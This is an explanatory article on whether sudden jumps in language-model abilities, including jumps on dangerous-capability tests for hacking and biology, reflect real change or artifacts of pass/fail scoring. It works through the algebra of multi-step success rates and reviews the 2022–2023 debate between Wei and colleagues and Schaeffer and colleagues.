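# Measurement effects and real jumps in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

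## What are sudden abilities, and how are dangerous capabilities tested?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, and often code or images. It is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size. In the main phase of training, called pre-training, the network predicts one piece of text after another, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the mistakes. The pre-training loss is the average error in these predictions, so a lower loss is better.

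Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

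Pre-training loss falls smoothly as models grow. One well-known formula, which its authors fitted to more than 400 models, gives the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 300 billion training tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.26 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 2.09 for 13 billion and 2.01 for 130 billion. The curve doesn't show a size at which a particular skill should appear, but some skills did seem to appear at a particular size.

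### The 2022 definition of an emergent ability

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that researchers would not have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of test score against training compute, the score stays flat at chance level and then rises sharply.

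Arithmetic is their best-known example. The test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, and then the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. GPT-3 managed four- and five-digit addition and subtraction only at its full size, with roughly 13 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter version.

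A second example, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even at full size, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the problem, and suggested a different architecture. But Google's PaLM scored above chance without that change once it reached 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

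These results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Wei and colleagues also list MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, on which models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing. Leading models now score over 90% on it. The scale at which an ability appears can also vary between models. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA stayed near chance with well over 100 billion parameters, a PaLM model with 62 billion did better than chance, possibly because of better training data.

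*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points to studies that call any ability "emergent" if nobody explicitly trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects to the 2022 definition because it describes the shape of a graph and leaves out the mechanism inside the model. If developers trained only large models, nobody would see that small ones lack the ability. The objection is fair if the definition is treated as a theory of how models learn, but it matters less for safety testing, where the practical problem is whether tests on today's models can show what the next ones will do.

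### Four meanings of "sudden"

Wei and colleagues compared fully trained models of different sizes, so the jumps they reported are sudden **relative to model scale**. Graphs of this kind usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and neighbouring models may differ several-fold in compute. A rise that looks sudden between two neighbouring points could therefore be gradual across the sizes in between, which nobody trained.

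An ability can also arrive suddenly **within one training run**, while the network's size stays the same. The standard example is "grokking", which researchers first observed on small mathematical tasks such as modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training on the same data, it quite abruptly starts to solve the new ones.

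Most people outside the laboratories see AI progress **between successive releases**. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Such a jump need not have much to do with scale. A new release can combine a larger network with better data, further training after pre-training, and more computation during use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to the last two. A change in how people use a model can also cause a jump. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step.

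Finally, a result can be sudden **against a forecast**, meaning it falls far from the trend fitted to earlier models. This depends as much on the forecasting method as on the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers several competing methods, including predictions from pre-training loss and from easier stand-in tasks. A gain that surprises a forecaster extrapolating from test scores may not surprise one using pre-training loss.

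A result can be sudden in one of these senses but not in another. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and fits a straight line to its leading models from before Mythos Preview. In September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 on the index, against 160.73 for the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 5. That increase is small and well inside the margin of error. But the score is clearly above the old line, so it would have surprised a forecaster who stopped collecting data in March. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the gap to a one-time upward shift that came with Mythos Preview, after which progress continued at roughly its former pace.

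### How a dangerous-capability test works

Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, without anyone training for them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a programme of tests for such risks. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it, or if the model itself pursued harmful ends. They proposed separate tests for whether a model is inclined to do harm. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes hacking, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

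Most tests use a set of items, each a question, task or challenge. The model makes one or more attempts at each item, often within a token budget, which caps how much text it may read and write. A metric, or scoring rule, turns the output into a number. The testers then compare the average with a human baseline or a cut-off they chose beforehand. They want to know the success rate, the true probability that an attempt succeeds, but they can only estimate it from a limited number of attempts.

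The most common cybersecurity test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The model either finds the string or fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives each model five attempts at each harder challenge, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level challenge. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

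Such challenges test skills in isolation, so the institute also built a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can score each step separately. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The two models compare differently when only complete takeovers count, because Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had finished it.

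Some newer tests give partial credit. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and awards up to 16 flags per flaw, for results ranging from a crash to full control. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 flags.

Biological tests use several kinds of scoring, as Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the company's 0.80 threshold for notable capability. A DNA-design test is far stricter, because a design must satisfy five criteria at once and even the lower of two levels of concern requires success on all ten pathogens in the test. Mythos 5.1 succeeded on one pathogen, although it got full marks on two of the five criteria. In addition to these automatic tests,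 specialists worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2.

Tests of AI research ability measure whether a model could do the work of the people who build it. In Anthropic's CoBench, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and must find the cause of a technical problem that engineers later solved. Another AI model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic expects a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

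Shevlane and colleagues propose using test results in a risk assessment that guides whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, and how tightly to secure it. Developers' safety policies now include danger thresholds, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. But test scores don't determine decisions as strictly as the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known biological or chemical weapons, so it filters the model's conversations and controls who may bypass the filters. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to create a novel weapon, relying heavily on specialists' reports that the model showed poor judgement and produced few original ideas. It still restricted access to some advanced biology. When Anthropic made the same judgement about Claude Mythos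 5 in June 2026, it called the case much less clear than for earlier models.

### Why false jumps would matter

Three features of these tests could make steady progress look like a jump. Pass/fail scoring counts an attempt that nearly succeeds the same as one that gets nowhere. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and middling models all score zero, or all score at chance level, which hides the differences between them. A test with few items or attempts gives a noisy estimate. For example, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reported that a later version of Mythos Preview, tested after the institute's first round, completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck alone can easily produce the difference between three successes and six.

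Researchers dispute how much of the apparent suddenness these features explain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes disagreement about how unpredictable the leaps really are, and the answer affects how developers should prepare. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test earlier and smaller models before a large training run, forecast the results for the new model, and test it at intervals during training. That plan works only if weaker models show some measurable sign of what is coming. If the jumps are artifacts of scoring, tests with finer scores, easier items or more attempts could reveal that sign early enough for a developer to build safeguards. If some jumps are real, weaker models may show no sign for even a better test to detect, and a developer would need safeguards ready before the tests gave any reason for them.

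## How can pass/fail scoring make steady improvement look sudden?

As models get larger, their pre-training loss can fall smoothly while their score on a test stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the same steady improvement can produce both curves, and that the sharp bend comes from the metric.

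### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose the average loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The exponent α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss, and c is the size at which the loss equals 1. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of one correct token:

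p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Now take an answer that is L tokens long, and assume that errors on different tokens are independent. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so all L tokens have to be correct:

exact-match score ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance gives partial credit. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has no missing or extra tokens, the average distance is about L(1 − p), where L is the number of tokens and p is the chance of getting each one right. The distance is therefore proportional to the error rate per token, 1 − p.

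As an invented example, let α be −0.5, c be 100 million parameters and the answer be 32 tokens long. A model with 1 billion parameters gets each token right 73% of the time and averages 8.7 wrong tokens, but produces a perfect answer only once in about 25,000 attempts. With 10 billion parameters, the average is 3.0 wrong tokens, and 4% of answers are perfect. With 100 billion, the average is 1.0 wrong token, and 36% of answers are perfect. Most of the fall in edit distance happens while the exact-match score is still close to zero.

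On the usual logarithmic axis for parameters, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. To raise the exact-match score from 5% to 50%, the loss has to fall by a factor of 4.3, whether the answer has 5 tokens or 500. With α at −0.5, that takes a 19-fold increase in parameters. The rise looks like a jump if developers have trained few models within that 19-fold range and the test can't distinguish one success in 25,000 from none.

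### A task with 32 steps

The same algebra applies to a long task, with steps in place of tokens. Take a task with 32 steps, the length of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Assume that the steps are equally hard, that they succeed or fail independently, and that a single failure makes the whole attempt fail.

| Success per step | Average failed steps out of 32 | Complete success |
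|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 98% | 0.6 | 52% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 73% |

Raising the success rate per step by one percentage point adds 0.04 points to the complete success rate when starting from 80%, about 1.5 points from 90%, and 20 points from 98%. Complete success goes from 5% to 50% while success per step only goes from about 91% to 98%. A tester who records only complete successes therefore sees a tenfold gain, while one who scores each step as a milestone sees a gain of seven points. That seven-point gain is a bigger improvement than it looks, because the failure rate per step falls fourfold, from 8.9% to 2.1%.

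Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives a task length of 34 steps if the model gets 98% of steps right, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A model that scores close to 100% on a test of single steps may still have most of its growth in task length to come.

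Small changes to the task can have equally large effects. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula to puzzles, with a 5% error rate per step. The Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, takes 31 moves with five discs, 63 with six and 127 with seven. The predicted success rates are 20%, 4% and 0.15%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain gains from reinforcement learning, in this case further training that rewards answers accepted by an automatic check. After training, the model could solve 22.6% of the tasks on which it had previously scored zero, and its average success rate on those newly solvable tasks was 0.60. The paper attributes the change to improvement on individual steps, whose probabilities of success multiply. The 0.60 average covers only the tasks that became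 solvable, so it overstates the effect of training across all the tasks.

### Comparing a hidden score with a cut-off

Jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long chain of tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes a second mechanism that can explain these jumps. The model has a continuous score Z that the tester doesn't see, and the metric records a success when Z is above a cut-off τ. The average recorded score is therefore P(Z > τ), the probability that Z exceeds the cut-off.

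If Z rises steadily with the logarithm of model size and has no random variation, the recorded score jumps from 0 to 1 at a single model size. Random variation spreads that rise over a range of sizes. If Z follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the recorded score goes from 10% to 90% as the average of Z rises by about 2.6 × s.

In multiple-choice grading, Z is the correct option's lead over the most probable wrong option, and τ is zero. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The grader takes the probability the model gives each option, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and gives the model the mark if the correct option's probability is highest. A model that gives 32% to the correct option and 34% to a wrong one scores 0, but it would score 1 if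 those two numbers were swapped.

Whether a multiple-choice answer is marked right depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. With four options, a 40% probability on the correct one is enough if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. This makes scores harder to predict from scale. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of the questions. After the probabilities were rescaled among the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting the results to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

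The two mechanisms need different remedies. In the p^L model, exact match is a *nonlinear* metric because every increase in p raises the expected score, if only slightly, so testers can detect the improvement with enough attempts. Multiple-choice grading is *discontinuous* because the mark on a question changes only when the correct option becomes the most probable. Repeating the question doesn't help, since the grader reads the same probabilities each time. The tester has to examine the probabilities themselves or add questions of other difficulties. Exact match also becomes discontinuous if the model always outputs its most probable token.

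### How the spread of difficulty sets the steepness

A test score averages many items, each with its own cut-off for passing. If the items are equally hard, they all change from fail to pass at about the same time, and the average rises sharply. If their difficulty varies widely, they change one after another, so the average climbs slowly even though each item changes abruptly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a single formula:

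score = σ(a(C − D))

A model's score is σ(a(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The slope a is larger when the items are closer together in difficulty. The score rises from 10% to 90% as capability rises by 4.4/a. Fitting the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that pace, scores would take eight years to rise from 10% to 90% on a test with a slope of 1, and about 19 months on a test with a slope of 5.

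If a test has easy items and very hard ones with nothing in between, the score can stall while models improve across the gap, then jump once they reach the hard items. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that a test can completely miss an improvement confined to a range of difficulty no wider than the test's largest gap, however many times testers repeat it. They found large gaps in many of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined. Adding three items per benchmark, rewritten to fall inside the gaps, shrank the three largest gaps by a combined 21% to 39%.

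### When the assumptions fail

The formula p^L assumes independent errors and a constant error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that real models violate both assumptions. Each violation changes the curve differently.

Errors tend to cluster, because an attempt that starts with a misunderstanding is likely to go wrong throughout. Suppose an agent understands the task in 80% of its attempts and gets 98% of steps right in those, but only 58% in the rest. It averages 90% per step, so the formula p^L predicts 3% complete success on 32 steps. The actual rate is 42%, because the attempts in which it understands the task succeed about half the time. Clustering therefore makes complete success appear at a lower average and rise more gradually. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* claims that p^L is an upper bound because one error makes the next more likely.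 This is not true in general. If the first error ruins the attempt, further errors can't lower the rate of complete success, but they do lower the average from which a tester would calculate p.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Postman, tested independence directly by giving 19 models chains of up to 20 connected subtasks in simulated online services. If success on each subtask were independent, the success rates on single subtasks would imply that the models completed 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, roughly what the formula would give for seven subtasks. (Both figures leave out two groups of tasks in which no model completed the longest chain.) Correlated competence probably explains part of the difference. Another part comes from the grading, which checks the final subtask but skips earlier ones that no later work depends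 on. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent fixes a fraction r of its failed steps, the failure rate per step drops from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 90%, the chance of completing all 32 steps of a task is 3% without repairs, 19% if the agent repairs half its failures and 52% if it repairs four-fifths. A model's rate of complete success can therefore rise sharply with no change in how often it gets a step right first time.

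Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. Accuracy on later turns declined even with a correct record of the earlier ones, and it declined further when the researchers planted wrong totals in that record. For such models, p^L overestimates success on long tasks if p is first-step accuracy. Planted errors didn't have this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer. Written reasoning also let models handle more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100.

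Results on realistic agent tasks give some idea of the net effect. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. The agent's chance of success is then p^L, with minutes in place of steps. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that times people on the tasks it gives to models.

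Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and λ grows as agents improve. A constant failure rate means k = 1, but Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, so the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted the correction and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. At that value, the success rate on any given task rises more slowly as agents improve. For it to rise from 5% to 50%, λ has to grow about 11-fold, compared with 4.3-fold at a constant failure rate. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, that takes about 25 months instead of 15.

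The reason for the falling rate is uncertain. Agents may be recovering from mistakes, but Ord had pointed out that a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the rate were constant within each task. Hamilton also found that METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well.

Differences in difficulty between steps matter most for interpreting a jump. Suppose that 31 of the 32 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one, such as finding a usable flaw in a program, succeeds 5% of the time. Complete success is just under 5%. If the hard step improves to 50% and nothing else changes, complete success rises to 48%, while average success per step rises only from 96.9% to 98.3%. The jump comes from the agent's tenfold improvement at the hard step, and if that improvement was abrupt, the gain in ability was too. A tester who looked only at the averages might wrongly attribute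 the jump to multiplying success rates across steps.

The algebra shows that steady improvement can produce a jump, but not that any particular jump arose this way. To find out whether one did, testers need success rates on the individual steps, from models on both sides of the jump and preferably from some in between. Zhao recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, reporting easy and hard items separately, and looking for measures inside the model that change before the visible score does. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced exact match with edit distance on GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth improvement.

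## What did the experiments behind the measurement explanation find?

The arithmetic result came from one of several tests that Schaeffer and colleagues ran in 2023. They also reanalysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, and tried to create artificial jumps in image-processing networks. BIG-Bench's creators had noticed in 2022 that accuracy on a task could jump while the loss improved gradually, and Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into testable predictions. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

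### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored and retested

In March 2023 OpenAI gave outside users access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match scoring, the models showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement with size was gradual, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring.

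The small models still scored about zero on exact match. To find out whether they really couldn't do the sums, the researchers kept exact-match scoring and generated more test questions. All four models then got more answers right than they would have by guessing.

They also predicted how scores would change with answer length. If errors multiply as the formula p^L implies, each extra digit should cut exact-match accuracy by a roughly constant factor and add a roughly constant amount to the edit distance. The results approximately matched both patterns. This was the most demanding prediction because it specified the shape of the curve as well as its smoothness.

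The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes this reading of the results. It points to irregularities in the edit-distance curves and objects that Schaeffer and colleagues called the match with their formula "qualitative" without giving error bounds or a statistical test. It also questions edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is off by 7,000 but only one edit away.

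The example is fair, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed edit distance only to track the error rate per token. The more serious problem is that a smooth edit-distance curve doesn't establish that the skill itself grew smoothly, because a model can get more digits right without getting better at addition. It might learn that a number in the 3,000s plus one in the 4,000s gives a sum starting with 7 or 8, and guess the first digit correctly about half the time, while still being unable to carry.

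The survey also criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their retest with more questions. They used a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The survey questions why this rise doesn't count as a jump, and on an ordinary axis it does. The extra questions showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but they didn't make the later rise less steep.

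Whether a steep rise in accuracy is also surprising depends on how the underlying success rate changes. The survey quotes figures for three-digit addition from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) that allow a rough check. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, the success rate per digit is the cube root of the accuracy on the whole answer.

| Model size | Whole answer right | Implied success per digit |
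|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The implied success per digit rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. The rise doesn't speed up where the accuracy jumps. This shows only that the figures are consistent with gradual improvement, because the calculation assumes the disputed formula.

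Four models are also very few for a claim about smoothness. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, and the set lacked the 13-billion-parameter version, the size at which Wei and colleagues had reported that performance began to rise in their own arithmetic test. Performance could have changed either gradually or abruptly between the two largest models tested.

### Which metrics produce jumps on BIG-Bench

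Other developers' models were mostly closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published scores for them. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should show up under every reasonable metric, while a jump created by the metric should show up under only a few.

To search for jumps they used a formula that *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) traces to BIG-Bench's creators, who called it "breakthroughness":

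emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared gap between neighbouring models)

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The score is high when the total improvement is large but the typical step from one model to the next is small, which means most of the improvement comes in a few big steps.

At most 5 of the 39 metrics in the analysis showed possible emergence for any combination of task and model family. The researchers then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. Jumps in that list appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

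These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Several of the 39 metrics measure things like gender bias, where nobody would expect a jump in ability. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics. If nearly every task used them, nearly every jump would appear under them whatever its cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the jumps were missing under the other metrics.

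They also warn that BIG-Bench produces so many curves that a few will look like jumps by chance. By their count, it has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the paper says about a million.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey, objects to the emergence score. It says Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if it scored above 100, although their text doesn't state a cut-off. The survey considers this too strict and suggests that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. It gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median gap between successive scores is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, despite the obvious leap from 20% to 90%. But 8.5 is also below the survey's suggested range, so the example is an argument against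 the formula and not just the cut-off.

The formula is very sensitive to how flat the curve is before it rises. Four models scoring 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 80% would have an emergence score of 800. Exact match often produces such flat stretches because weak models score near zero, whereas a continuous metric usually shows some change between them. High emergence scores are therefore likely to be concentrated in metrics with a floor. This weakens the 5-in-39 result, but not the result from the hand-labelled list, which didn't depend on the formula.

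### LaMDA and the Brier score

The outputs of Google's LaMDA models were available through BIG-Bench, so here Schaeffer and colleagues could change the metric and compare. They picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, a measure that meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade probability forecasts. For a question with several options it is

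Brier score = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that puts all its probability on one wrong option scores 2. For questions with two possible outcomes, Schaeffer and colleagues describe a simpler version, (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct one. The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true probabilities.

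Suppose a model gives 32% probability to the correct option, 34% to one wrong option and 17% to each of two others. Its Brier score is 0.64. If a slightly better model swaps the top two probabilities, the score improves to 0.60, but the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1.

LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but the demonstration is small. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* counts three tasks on which changing the metric removed a jump, and notes that another example, Swahili–English proverbs, showed no jump under either metric.

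A smoother curve is also not necessarily easier to forecast. In their later study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score and the multiple-choice grade both followed training compute less closely than the raw probability of the correct answer did, because both also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. This corrects the 2023 paper, which had treated "smooth, continuous, predictable" as if they went together.

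### Artificial jumps in vision models

If metrics create jumps, researchers should be able to produce one deliberately by choosing the right metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on vision models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported abilities appearing abruptly in them.

The researchers trained small networks called autoencoders to squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The error in the rebuilt image fell smoothly as they widened the layer. They then defined a metric that counted only the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

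Two further experiments applied all-or-nothing scoring to networks that classified images, one using handwritten characters from many alphabets and the other using handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size. When a network got credit only for classifying a whole group of images correctly, the curve of score against size bent sharply, and the bend looked sharper when the researchers plotted only a few network sizes.

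The vision experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a curve like the published ones. The researchers designed these metrics to produce a jump, so the experiments can't show that the published curves arose this way.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Wei and colleagues considered the measurement explanation in 2022, before Schaeffer and colleagues tested it. They accepted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers, but called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation".

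Part of their evidence came from three tasks in which the model writes out an answer. They scored these with all the metrics BIG-Bench supplied, including BLEU, which counts runs of words the model's answer shares with a reference answer; ROUGE, which looks for words that appear in the same order in both answers; and BLEURT, in which a trained model rates their similarity. All three give credit for partly right answers, and the jump remained under every one.

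Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply. In simulations, ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. The version of ROUGE they examined can combine matches from several reference answers, which favours models that already make few mistakes. The conference version of their paper adds a similar analysis of BLEU, which multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. The three-word answer "hello there general" gets a BLEU score of 0 even when it matches the reference perfectly, because it contains no run of four words.

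This reply shows that ROUGE and BLEU could have produced the jumps on those three tasks, but simulations can't establish that they did. Schaeffer and colleagues also have no corresponding analysis of BLEURT. To settle this, someone would have to rescore the models' actual answers with a metric that changes more evenly with the error rate.

Wei and colleagues also objected that many jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and errors can't accumulate over a long answer. This is a good argument against an explanation based on exact match alone. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice grading is discontinuous and can produce a jump by itself.

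The 2023 experiments don't directly address a third objection. Wei and colleagues pointed out that all-or-nothing grading of a final answer doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should also rise suddenly. The arithmetic tests scored only the answers, so there were no intermediate steps to examine.

### What the loss showed

Wei and colleagues had also calculated the cross-entropy loss, which is the pre-training loss measured on a task's correct answers, for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. If the loss fell while the score was still at chance level, the smaller models were improving in a way the score didn't measure, whereas a flat loss meant they weren't improving.

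Cross-entropy loss fell on all six tasks as the LaMDA models grew. Models with up to about 27 billion parameters scored close to chance, but the larger ones among them gave more probability to the correct answers. This is good evidence for the measurement explanation, and it came from the researchers who had defined emergent abilities.

But the curves weren't simply smooth. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss had an "elbow", a point where it began to improve faster, at the same model size where the test score took off. On the three classification tasks, the researchers also compared the average log-probability of the correct options with that of the wrong ones. The two averages separated at a certain size, and performance on the task rose substantially there. (One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.)

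A model can give more probability to the correct answer because it has learned what answers to such questions look like, but this raises the probability of wrong options too. Picking the right option requires telling them apart. The early fall in the loss may therefore partly reflect progress on something other than the skill the test was meant to measure. Wei and colleagues could see the improvement that the score hid, but they couldn't use it to predict the model size at which the score would rise.

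### Wei's reply and the charge of hindsight

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei conceded that some jumps become smooth under a different metric, but he did not think this made them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is close but of little use. For many tasks, exact match measures what people care about. Schaeffer and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They wrote that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has thresholds.

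Wei's stronger objection is that he had seen no substantial evidence that researchers could use a smooth substitute metric to forecast the score that matters. He agreed that such a metric would be very significant if they could. He also pointed out that substitute metrics aren't smooth on every task. On a task that involves transcribing words from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the cross-entropy loss had a large kink.

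Wei then addressed two objections to the way researchers draw the graphs. The first is that a logarithmic axis for model size creates the jump. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. The second is that the curve would be smooth if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei thought this reasonable in theory, but replied that a forecaster who sees only the flat part still can't tell when the rise will begin, however smooth it is. He wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

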